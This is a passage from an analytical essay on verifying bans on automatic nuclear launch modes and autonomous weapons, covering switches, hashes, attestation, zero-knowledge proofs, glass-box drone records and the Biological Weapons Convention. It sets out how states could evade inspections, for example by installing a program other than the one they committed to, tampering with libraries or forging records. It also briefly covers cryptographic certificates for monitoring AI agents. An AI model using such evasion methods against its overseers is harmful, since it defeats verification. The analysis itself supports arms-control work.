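A state could also use hardware instead of software for the decisive step. Suppose the only wire from the order unit to the transmitter runs through a switch that closes only while somebody turns a key. While the switch is open, no program can send an order along that wire, however well disguised the program is. Inspectors would trace the wire and look at the switch, and they could also see whether a hand or a nuclear explosion detector operates it, which no proof about the software can show.

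The switch has to spring open when the officer lets go. If an officer could turn the key on Monday and leave it turned, sensors could send the order on Thursday, and the system would be in an automatic mode. No motor or relay may move the switch's contacts, and no device beyond the switch may store the order and release it later, when the sensors report an attack. The switch has to come after every step that depends on sensor data.

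A switch can show that a person decided on the launch only if it is located where the order originates. A crew operating a switch at the launcher might be obeying an order that a computer had issued.

The greater difficulty is that a switch cannot block a launch order sent by another route. Perimeter's command missiles provided such a route. The Soviet Union could have shown inspectors a genuine key in every missile crew's control room, and the command missiles could still have launched the force without anyone turning those keys. The host could close this route by making the silo receivers depend on the crew's switch, but the command missiles would then be useless if the crew was dead. A state that wants to be able to retaliate after losing its crews is unlikely to agree, even if a human would always give the order. It might be more willing to accept a switch at the reserve post that controls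 the command missiles, but it would have to reveal the post.

If launch codes were harder to copy, inspectors could more easily rule out parallel paths by counting the devices able to issue a valid order. In *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command*, a report for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Forden (2019) proposes equipment that might help. It uses a *physical unclonable function*, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences make it produce the same unpredictable number every time someone turns it on. A warhead would use that number to generate its secret key whenever it needed to decode an order, so no computer would have to store the key. Forden suggests that the command centre might generate its secret key in a similar way.

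He wants to stop hackers from stealing launch codes and to count warheads using a separate circuit in each one. He does not discuss whether a human sent the order. But if only five devices in a country could produce a valid order, inspectors could look for a hand-operated switch on each of them.

Two gaps would remain. The warheads might also accept orders from an undeclared sixth device, so inspectors would have to check which devices can send them valid orders. And a leader could use one of the five devices to prepare an order in advance, then store it in a machine that transmits it when detectors report an attack. The machine would need no secret key, because the prepared order is only data. Requiring each order to include a new random number generated by the warhead would prevent this. But that requires two-way communication, which a missile in a silo may not have with a rocket flying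 overhead. Forden also says the circuits need more research before anyone could rely on them for the lifetime of a nuclear weapon.

### Why searching for AI chips finds little

Inspectors could skip the software and look for the specialised chips that run AI. These chips perform many calculations at once, use less precise numbers than ordinary processors, and have memory close by. Mittelsteadt suggests this search as a quick first check. It reveals fewer secrets than reading code, since an inspector can't easily steal a circuit board's design by glancing at it.

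He accepts that ordinary processors can also run AI, only more slowly. He thinks this may not matter much for a large drone or a vehicle, because a machine that reacts too slowly poses little threat. That argument fails for nuclear launch. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a processor that took a minute to reach a decision would be fast enough.

An automatic launch mode needs only a few lines of ordinary logic, which the chip in a washing machine could run. Finding no AI chips would therefore hardly change an analyst's estimate of whether such a mode exists, and finding some might not change it much either, because a state may legitimately use them to interpret radar data. A search for AI chips would be most useful inside a verification zone where the host had promised that no neural network was in the path of the launch order, because the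 host would at least have to explain any AI chip found there.

### Comparing hashes a year apart

Inspectors could use cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of files, to tell whether the host has changed an approved program. In Mittelsteadt's example, a standard method called SHA-256 turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a 64-character hash.

Suppose inspectors approve the program and settings of an order unit in March 2027 and record the hash of each. They return a year later and calculate both hashes again. The hashes below are invented and shortened to their first and last characters.

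| File | March 2027 | March 2028 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order program | 9c41…e07b | 9c41…e07b | Match |
| Settings | 52d8…1fa6 | b6f0…83cc | No match |

The match shows that the program file is identical to the earlier one. The chance that a different file would have the same hash by accident is about one in 10^77. Before the first inspection, a dishonest host might try to prepare two programs with the same hash, one harmless and one not. For SHA-256, this would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second. Some older hash methods are much weaker.

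The match does not show that the inspectors were right to approve the program in 2027. If they missed an automatic mode then, the program still contains it and the hash still matches. The computer may also be running a different file from the one the host presented, and the result covers only this computer.

A mismatch between the two hashes of the settings shows only that the settings have changed. It does not show whether the host corrected a telephone number or switched on an automatic mode, so inspectors would have to examine the new settings.

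A hash hides a long program well, but inspectors can uncover a short secret by trying every possibility. Suppose they know everything in the settings file except how many minutes the system waits before treating the leaders as dead. They could calculate the hash for each possible wait until one matched. A laptop could try all 1,440 minutes in a day almost at once. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping the number secret. The resulting hash is called a *commitment*. Like a sealed envelope, it stops the host from changing the contents and anyone else from reading them.

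Even an honest comparison can miss tampering outside the file. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), using a radiation detector of the kind inspectors might use on warheads. They left the analysis program alone and replaced functions in a library it used. In one attack, the altered library counted a random 10% of gamma rays twice, but only during the hour of the planned inspection. A host could then remove 10% of a warhead's nuclear material without changing the reading, and the hash of the analysis program would still match.

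Vavrek and colleagues propose testing the whole instrument. Before handing it over, inspectors run it with a secret series of random settings, including clock times, and record the results. They repeat the series when they get the instrument back. This test detected both kinds of tampering the researchers tried. If the altered library is active for one hour in a week, each random time from that week has a 1 in 168 chance of falling in that hour, so 500 such times have about a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

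The method is less promising for a command computer, because random tests would miss a mode hidden behind a long secret code. The host would also have to let foreigners feed random inputs into its launch equipment.

*Remote attestation* lets a computer report the hashes of its programs, so inspectors can check them between visits. A security chip records the hash of each program as it loads. The inspectors send a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, using a secret key built into the chip. Because the number is new each time, the host cannot replay an old answer. With daily checks, a change could go undetected for much less time than with annual visits.

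A valid answer shows that some computer with a genuine chip has reported loading the approved programs, but not that this computer controls the missiles. The host could use one computer running the approved programs to answer the inspectors and another to issue the orders. With a good laboratory and unlimited time, it might also extract the chip's key. States would have objections too, because a launch computer that answers foreign messages gives attackers another way in, and a submarine that answers them may reveal its position.

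Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that picks up the electromagnetic emissions of a working computer and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. In one American military research project, a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But an automatic mode added after the inspection might run for the first time when it launches the missiles, and by then the alarm would be too late. Spies also use these emissions to find out what a computer is doing, so a host would be wary of a sensor next to its launch equipment.

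### What happened when Norway inspected Britain

Most of these checks require inspectors to enter a command post. *Managed access* rules let the host protect secrets unrelated to the agreement during these visits, for instance by covering equipment or limiting where inspectors can go.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a December 2010 exercise in managed access. Norwegians played inspectors checking the dismantlement of nuclear warheads, and Britain played the host at its Atomic Weapons Establishment. The British team had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

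The inspectors received no building plans, and the host described the building so vaguely that they misunderstood its purpose. They could not work out how someone might secretly remove nuclear material. The host would not discuss how it had made the warhead containers, so the inspectors could not judge whether a cheat could get around their seals or radiation detector. Fire and explosives rules further limited what they could do. They left with an incomplete picture of the building and its role in the dismantlement process.

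Inspectors looking for a parallel launch path would have a similar problem. They would need to understand the whole command system to know where a second order unit might be, and the host would have good reason not to explain it.

Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that foreigners can enter sensitive nuclear sites without compromising national security if both sides agree on detailed procedures beforehand. They also suggested that a host could reveal some classified information, such as how it protects a building, and then change its security to compensate. This would work for guards and locks, but not for a buried command post that takes years to replace.

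### Instruments that show only a green or red light

An *information barrier* lets inspectors use a measurement that they are not allowed to see. The instrument measures something secret, compares it with an agreed limit and shows only whether the object passes. Norway and Britain built one that measures gamma rays from plutonium to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is high enough for weapons-grade material. They tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its analysis, and tested it again in 2014. It worked in the laboratory, but they warned that using it in a real inspection would still be difficult.

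A similar device could check launch software. The host would load the software's source code into a sealed computer, which would run an agreed analysis program and show a green light only if no launch order could leave without the key. The computer would then erase everything.

Both sides would have to trust the device. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, uses separate terms for the two kinds of trust. *Certification* assures the host that the instrument will not leak secrets. *Authentication* assures the inspectors that it is working properly and that the host has not tampered with it. These aims conflict because the host wants to examine the instrument thoroughly before letting it near a weapon, which gives the host an opportunity to tamper with it.

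Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, inspectors sent their neutron detectors, or copies of them, 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining the equipment and partly taking it apart, with the inspectors present. Between inspections, the host stored the equipment in its own building. The inspectors' main safeguard was to check that the detectors responded to a known radioactive source. Vavrek and colleagues call authentication "an open problem in arms control". An analysis program would be much more complicated than a neutron counter.

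But nobody needs to keep an inspection tool's design secret, so authenticating the tool is easier in that respect than inspecting a command system. Norway and Britain designed theirs together from ordinary parts. They wrote its software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in low-level code close to machine instructions, to find out which was easier to authenticate. *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) describes how formal methods can help check such software. States could have the design proved correct and then choose at random which of several identical devices to use and which to take apart.

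A larger problem is that an information barrier for code checks whatever file the host gives it. Participants at a workshop that Norway and Britain held in 2011 used the term *initialization problem* for the equivalent problem with warheads, which is how inspectors can know that an object entering the process is what the host claims. Unlike plutonium, which gives off radiation, a launch computer gives off no comparable signal to show which program it is running.

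### Comparing warheads without seeing them

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the two buckets match in every pair, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number. Bob does not learn that number, because he never knew how many marbles were already in the tenth pair.

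Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes a version in which Bob has an even chance of catching a dishonest Alice in each round. Her chance of escaping detection through five rounds is about 3%. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) similarly gave 95% confidence after five rounds for a warhead inspection.

The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. The host shines neutrons through a warhead and prepares a set of detectors with the "negative" of the resulting image, so detectors start with a high count where the warhead lets few neutrons through. The inspectors then put a warhead in front of the detectors and turn on the neutron beam. If it matches, every detector ends near the same agreed total, as if nothing had been in the way, and this flat image reveals nothing about the design. In 2012 simulations, Glaser and colleagues used a related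 method and could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) presents a fuller version of their work, still based on calculations.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method with real neutrons. Their "warhead" was an arrangement of five-centimetre aluminium and steel cubes, and they used seven detectors in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. An identical arrangement gave an even result. When they reversed the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one, the result was unmistakably uneven. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. An identical object would produce a result at least that uneven about 1.3% of the time, so they recommended a stricter test or more measurements for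 such cases.

The host could also cheat by preparing negatives of fake warheads. Suppose it presents one real warhead and nine identical fakes, with one real negative and nine fake ones. The inspectors assign the negatives at random, so there is a 10% chance that every object gets the right one. If the measurement misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host escapes with probability

```
0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19
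```

or 19%, and repeating the inspection reduces this further. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatch produces an image that is no longer flat.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment with another method, which compares objects by the neutron energies they absorb. Inspectors can work out only upper limits on the amounts of material. No method is ready for a treaty, and *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* notes that even the best protocol is "still not entirely formulated".

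These methods need a reference warhead that the inspectors know to be real. They could take one from a missile in service, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. This does not work for a ban on automatic modes, because a genuine computer from a working command post might have an automatic mode. Comparison can show that 500 machines are the same as one approved machine, but somebody has to approve that machine first. Hashes make the comparison easier for software.

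Comparing hardware might be more useful. Inspectors could take one circuit board apart, then use a zero-knowledge method to check that the boards in service match it, without seeing the design of those boards. The equipment would have to detect differences far smaller than a five-centimetre cube.

### Proofs about a secret program

Cryptographers can also apply zero-knowledge proofs to software. The host commits to its program, as in the sealed envelope, and proves that the program inside obeys a public rule. The rule for a launch system could be very short:

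```
always (order_sent → key_turned)
```

The rule is that an order goes out only while somebody is turning the key. Inspectors would learn that the program obeys this rule, but not how the program works or which command posts it lists. If the method worked for real launch software, it would remove the best reason for keeping that software secret.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for small systems. One version examines every state the program can be in and handles about 4,000 states within two hours. The other works with the program's rules instead of its individual states. Its reported limit is about two million states, and it only works on programs made up of fairly simple arithmetic rules. For a common procedure for setting up a connection between computers, the second version took about a minute to produce a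 proof and ten seconds to check one. These times stayed the same as the number of states grew from 32 to about 33,000, because the number of rules hardly changed.

This is encouraging for an order unit with 40 yes-or-no inputs, because its designers might be able to describe it in a few dozen rules despite the many possible input combinations. A whole command system would be far beyond the prototype. Proofs that keep the code secret still lag far behind ordinary proofs, which now cover programs as large as Signal's.

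Berrang and colleagues' method hides the program but publishes a certificate that helps inspectors check it. They also warn that a badly chosen certificate could reveal how the program works, and they describe choosing safe certificates systematically as an open problem. A host would have to make sure that its certificate did not reveal, for instance, the order in which reserve posts take over.

*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) improves a different method, which proves that nothing can make a given logical formula true. For a launch system, the formula could describe a case in which an order goes out without the key. The older version handled 220 of 510 test proofs within 32 gigabytes of memory, and the new one handles about 62% more. But the method hides only the proof, so inspectors would see the formula describing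 the launch program.

*Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) is narrower still, concerning whether two text-search patterns accept the same texts. But the field is moving quickly, and its methods may soon work, if they don't already, on an order unit deliberately kept simple.

Even a perfect proof would leave the initialization problem unsolved. Suppose the host writes program A, which never sends an order without the key, and program B, which has an automatic mode. The host could commit to A, truthfully prove that the committed program needs the key, and then install B. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only the committed program.

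To check that the program in the machine matches the commitment, inspectors could choose an order unit and attach an instrument that both sides had built. The instrument would copy the program from the unit's memory, add the host's secret random number, and show a green light if the result matched the commitment, so nobody would have to read the code. But the inspectors would need to authenticate the instrument and confirm that the processor was running the program in that memory. They would also need to check that a person controls the key signal, and look for other order units.

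Another approach is to attach a proof to every order. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that AI agents supply a certificate with each action to show that the action follows a fixed policy. It also describes zero-knowledge virtual machines, which can prove that a program ran correctly. A missile could reject any order that lacked a proof that the approved program had produced it after someone turned the key. Secretly installing program B would then achieve nothing unless B could imitate the key signal. But inspectors would have to check the receivers in the missiles instead, and commanders would probably resist a new step that could block a genuine order if it failed.

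Together, these methods could replace most of the code reading for a new, carefully designed order unit. They would help much less with old systems, and hardly at all with finding a second order unit. The host would have to reveal less code but more about its equipment, including how many order units it has and where they are. A state that relies on hidden command posts may find this just as hard to accept.

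| Method | Can it show that the program needs the key? | Can it show that this program is on the machine? | Does it check hardware and wiring? | Does it detect later changes? | Does it help find a second system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification zone | Yes, for the part inspectors open | No | Partly, if inspectors can trace the wires | No | No |
| Hand-operated switch | Unnecessary on that route | Unnecessary on that route | Yes, for the switch and its wires | Partly, with seals and repeat visits | No |
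| Order devices that are hard to copy | No | No | Partly | No | Partly, by making the devices countable |
| Search for AI chips | No | No | Only for AI chips | No | No |
| Hash comparison | No | Partly: it checks a file, not what is running | No | Yes, for the files inspectors hash | No |
| Remote attestation | No | Yes, if the chip is secure and in the right machine | Partly | Yes | No |
| Repeated random tests | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
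| Information barrier for code | Yes | Only if it copies the program from the machine | No | No | No |
| Neutron comparison | No | No | In principle, against an approved sample | On repeat visits | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for a small program | No | No | No | No |

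## Records that show human control after the event

Inspections, switches and proofs are meant to show in advance that a machine cannot act without a human. Gubrud and Altmann think nobody can show this for a weapon's software, so in 2013 they proposed mainly checking attacks after they happen. Their treaty would ban fully autonomous weapons and require a human decision behind every attack. The attacking state would keep records that outsiders could later use to tell whether a human had made that decision. The scheme was designed for armed drones and other remotely controlled weapons, and Altmann updated it in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

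### From the operator's hands to a sealed record

A drone operator's console would record what the operator saw, the commands the console received, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also record codes identifying the operator and the commander responsible for the attack. Physical keys might hold these codes, and the weapon would not work without them.

The state keeps a record of the attack, made up of the data from just before the operator selects a target until just after the order to fire. A device on the console calculates a cryptographic hash of the record and stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be open to examination. A second glass box on the drone records when a missile leaves or a gun fires, stores a hash of the drone's own data, and receives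 the console's hash over the radio link.

The entries for one attack might look like this (the times and hashes are invented):

```
14:03:09.8   console   order to fire       hash 7e1c…40ab
14:03:10.9   drone     missile launched    hash 51f9…c2d6
14:03:11.5   drone     console's hash received: 7e1c…40ab
```

The order came 1.1 seconds before the launch, so it could have caused the launch. The drone held the console's hash, which shows that the two were in contact. If the missile had left before the order, or if the drone had held no hash from any console, investigators would have reason to suspect that the drone had fired without an order.

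An international organisation would collect the hashes during regular inspections, when it would check that the boxes were working and properly installed. In Altmann's later version, the organisation could also download them from a national server. Anyone who broke into its database could read the time stamps and learn when a state had attacked and how often, although Gubrud and Altmann say that an intruder would find only "strings of gibberish".

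The organisation could ask for the records of randomly chosen attacks, or investigate one that looked suspicious. Altmann gives two possible signs of an autonomous attack: weapons that react faster than a person could, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any realistic number of operators could control. The state would hand over the original data, and the organisation would recalculate the hash and compare it with the stored one. To protect military secrets, the organisation would wait until the data no longer mattered to the fighting. That could take months, but probably not much more than a year.

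Most of the technology is ordinary. Altmann notes that armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, and he expects the extra cost to be negligible. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes how rivals that distrust each other's hash methods can use both together. If Russia prefers its own standard and the United States prefers SHA-256, they can combine the two, and the seal is secure as long as at least one of the methods is.

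### Forged records, refusals and lost drones

A hash stops a state from rewriting a record after an accusation, but it does not show that the record was true when the recorder sealed it. For example, the state could let software choose the target while feeding the recorder a video of an operator's hands filmed the day before.

Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave an order, and claim only that the evidence can be made hard to forge. A forger would need matching video, screen data, key codes and drone data within moments of the attack. Altmann and Sauer suggest in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that a blockchain, a database that resists later changes, might improve the boxes. But a blockchain too would protect only what the box had already stored.

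The scheme therefore depends on whether inspectors can trust the cameras, clocks and wires that feed the boxes. Vavrek and colleagues consider this authentication problem unsolved, and Altmann agrees that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

A state might also refuse to release a record, or say that it lost the data in the fighting. The hash proves that a record existed, so the state could not deny making one. Altmann expects states to cooperate because they want to demonstrate their compliance, and the records would also let an honest state refute a false accusation, but a guilty state has neither reason to cooperate. A refusal would break the treaty, but other governments would not know whether the state was hiding an autonomous attack or a military secret.

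Many drones do not return from their missions. For weapons that destroy themselves when they attack, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station just before it attacks, and that the station calculate both hashes. This saves the data but weakens the check, because both hashes then come from equipment the attacker holds. He says the rules for such weapons still need to be worked out.

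Some evidence does not depend on the attacker's records. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests that investigators examine captured drones for flight logs, images and circuitry. A drone that apparently cannot receive remote commands probably acted on its own. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, but Russia and Ukraine lose so many that an investigator could examine a large number. In peacetime, nuclear command systems leave no similar wreckage for investigators to examine.

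States are far from accepting a duty to keep such records, even for drones. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, negotiators deleted a call for the weapons' effects to be "traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch asked negotiators to restore it in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends With Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

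### A system that may act only once

Records can work well for drones because drones attack often. If a state carries out 1,000 drone attacks in a year, and 20 of them are autonomous and lack convincing records of human control, an organisation that examines 100 attacks at random has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20. The organisation would find out months late, but a few illegal drone attacks rarely decide a war. Other states could still respond before the violator gained much of an advantage, so the scheme could meet the standard of effective verification.

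Gubrud and Altmann did not claim that it would do so for nuclear weapons. They considered their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and "nonstrategic military targets", but expected that strategic weapons might need stronger ones, which states could add to the treaty later. Using the records to check a nuclear command system extrapolates from their design.

In the simplified launch chain described earlier, one glass box on the order unit would seal the record of an officer turning the key, and a second box at the silo would record when the missile left. After an automatic launch, the officer's record would be missing or false, and investigators could in principle discover this.

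Other states would discover the violation too late. Altmann's organisation might not request the data for months, and faster reporting would not help much, because the first suspicious entry would appear only after the launch order had gone out. The benefit of an automatic mode is assured retaliation, and the scheme would fail the standard of effective verification because other states could no longer deny the violator that benefit by the time there was a record to examine. Fujimoto and Benz similarly say of military AI in general that there are no methods for detecting harmful outcomes "before they manifest".

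Records would not deter much either. Gubrud and Altmann think the prospect of an inquiry should be enough to stop states from using autonomous weapons. This is plausible for a government that expects sanctions or disgrace after a drone attack. But a leader who switches on a system like the one Korobushin described expects it to act only if the leader is dead and the country is in ruins, so the threat of an inquiry a year later would mean very little.

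The records could matter after a single mistaken launch that did not lead to a wider war. Investigators would want to know whether a person or a program had sent the order. If a program had sent it, the record would show that the leaders had not ordered an attack, but also that they had kept a banned launch mode. The government would have to decide whether it would rather be seen as having attacked deliberately or as having violated the ban.

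### Exercises, test launches and alerts

Nuclear forces rarely act in war, but they practise constantly. States could seal records of exercises, missile tests and alerts in the same way, and open some of them before anything went wrong.

Records of test launches are the most promising, because other states can see the launches. A rival that tracks every long-range missile test can ask for a matching record of each one. For the November 1984 test, a trustworthy recording from inside the radio station near Moscow would have shown whether anyone there had pressed a button. States have shared test data before. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, provided for the United States and Russia to exchange flight data from up to five missile tests a year.

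Exercises in a bunker are harder to check, since a rival may not know that they have taken place. But their records could help identify officers who approve whatever the screen recommends, which code inspection cannot do. The organisers could put a false attack on the warning screens in some exercises without telling the officers. If the officers ordered a launch in all 50 exercises, including ten in which a telephone call would have exposed the error, the human in the loop would be adding very little. A state would probably be reluctant to share such a result, from which an enemy would also learn how easy its officers were to fool.

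Real alerts test the same judgment under pressure. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019), Altmann told the German parliament of about a dozen known Cold War cases in which a false report of a nuclear missile attack led to launch preparations. He considers the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 especially dangerous, as it could have led to a nuclear "counter"-attack if Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had not judged it false. Altmann and Sauer write that human reasoning led to restraint in all the false alarms they discuss, and that double checks then showed there was no attack. Sealed records of later alerts could show whether officers still make such checks and, if the glass box monitored the switch, whether anyone had turned on an automatic mode.

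Good conduct on all these occasions would not rule out a dormant mode. In an exercise, an officer turns the key and the order goes out, whether or not the software also has an automatic setting that nobody has switched on. An analyst who thought a dormant mode was 20% likely would still think so after a hundred such records. Uneventful alerts would not help much either. Even if it was switched on, an automatic mode with Perimeter's conditions would not launch during a false satellite warning, because no nuclear weapon would have exploded.

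Gubrud and Altmann partly answer this for drones by arguing that powerful autonomous weapons would probably need extensive testing under autonomous control, which a state would find hard to hide. A launch rule a few lines long needs much less testing, and engineers could do it in a laboratory with the transmitter disconnected and no glass box present. If their tests had a 30% chance of leaving a trace in the sealed records, clean records would lower the analyst's suspicion only from 20% to about 15%.

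Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle here than for drones. Altmann's delay protects a drone operator because last year's battlefield information has little value, but a video from a reserve command post might reveal parts of the chain of command that stay the same for decades. The state could seal each part of the record separately and open only the part that shows the key turning. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes similar challenges for warhead records, which let a rival check one fact without seeing the others. But an exercise record is easier to forge when the state opens less of it, because fewer details have to agree.

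A state could start without waiting for a treaty. *Demonstrative Verification* (2025), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could prove its restraint without a treaty partner. For example, it could limit its deployed missiles and periodically show that some silos were empty. A public random number generator would help choose the silos so that the state could not pick convenient ones, and satellite images would provide independent evidence.

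A similar arrangement for nuclear exercises could use the trusted intermediary that Altmann suggests for drone records. Each year, the state would give the intermediary the hashes of, say, 40 exercise records, and the intermediary would examine four selected using a public random number. This would prevent the state from choosing its best footage after the event. The state could still decide which exercises to record, and satellites could not reveal the unrecorded ones to the intermediary.

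## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, though nearly every state has joined it. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, describes it as essentially "a gentleman’s agreement with diplomatic trappings". The Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, broke it from the start. Diplomats in Geneva are still arguing about how to check compliance.

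### A ban that turns on purpose

Article I forbids states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

The first of these bans does not list germs or set quantity limits. A list would have been easier to apply, but it would have banned legitimate work. Vaccine makers grow dangerous bacteria, armies need small amounts of them to test masks and detectors, and doctors inject botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms. A list would also have gone out of date as soon as somebody made a germ that was not on it. The drafters therefore banned any type or quantity that lacks a peaceful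 justification. A laboratory can plausibly claim that a few grams of dried anthrax are for testing detectors, but nobody could plausibly say that of several tonnes. For amounts in between, other governments have to judge the owner's purpose.

Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, says the rule's breadth has kept the treaty relevant through fifty years of scientific progress. But that breadth also makes violations hard to prove, particularly now that a weapon may consist largely of data, design software and made-to-order DNA.

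Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned. In 1996 the parties agreed that the convention rules out use as well. Article I does not mention research either. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at making the weapons, but the final text covers only development and later stages. A state may therefore study a germ up to some undefined point where research becomes development.

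### Why the drafters did without inspectors

Britain started the negotiations in 1968 by proposing to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. British officials did not believe anyone could verify a biological ban in the usual sense, because a weapons laboratory could be small and would look much like any other laboratory. They thought the only alternative to a ban without inspections was no ban at all, and that a ban without inspections was worth the risk.

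The risk seemed acceptable partly because biological weapons seemed to be poor weapons. Germs take days to act, depend on the weather, and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and an American biological programme would help show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In November 1969, before any treaty required it, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stocks destroyed, so the treaty later required the United States to give up very little more.

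The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons. It accepted a separate biological treaty in March 1971 but still opposed foreign inspection. The British drafts would at least have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports that biological weapons had been used. The United States and the Soviet Union left that provision out of their joint text of August 1971.

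Washington's reasoning made sense for its own interests. It saw little value in biological weapons, but the drafters had no evidence that the Soviet leadership agreed.

### What Articles V and VI offer instead

A state that suspects a violation can invoke Article V, which requires the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems but does not require the accused state to allow inspections. Later conferences agreed that any party could request a formal meeting of all the parties. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. Russia did so in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and CBW Events (2022), a series of reports on the treaty's meetings, records that the parties met that September. Neither meeting settled the dispute.

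Under Article VI, a state can complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the five permanent members, which have the largest nuclear and military establishments, can veto an investigation of themselves or their friends. Russia also tried this route in November 2022, when it asked the Council to set up a commission on the Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

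In 1986 the parties added confidence-building measures, which are annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence work and unusual disease outbreaks. The reports are not legally required, nobody checks them, and many states do not send them.

### How the Soviet Union broke the ban

The Soviet Union had run a military biological weapons programme for decades. After signing the convention, the leadership expanded it and set up Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974. Biopreparat was officially a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines, and it did make some. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed about 30,000 people at some 40 sites, and that the whole Soviet programme employed about twice as many. These are one insider's figures, but other former participants and later historians describe a programme on a similar scale.

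Much of the Soviet program was standby capacity. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime work, but did not need to in peacetime. An automatic launch mode could similarly stay switched off until a crisis, though it would not need a row of large buildings as the plant did.

Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme. Neither side could check on the other. A country that complies with an unverifiable ban has no good way to prove it, and Soviet officials who wanted their own programme could use doubts about the American one to justify it.

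The clearest sign of the violation was an accidental release of anthrax spores from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, on 2 April 1979. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and repeated this explanation when the United States asked about the outbreak in March 1980. Several American scientists found it credible. The United States could not rely on Article VI to get an investigation, because the Soviet Union could have vetoed one.

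Russia let an American team into the city in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues, who published the results in *Science* in 1994, worked out where the victims had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running downwind from the military site. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Bad meat would not have caused cases to line up with the wind. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

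That estimate is alarming for anyone who hopes to verify a biological ban, since an amount too small to notice on a laboratory bench killed dozens of people. But the accident also shows that biological weapons can leave evidence that exposes a secret program. Outsiders could still study the graves, hospital records and dead livestock thirteen years later.

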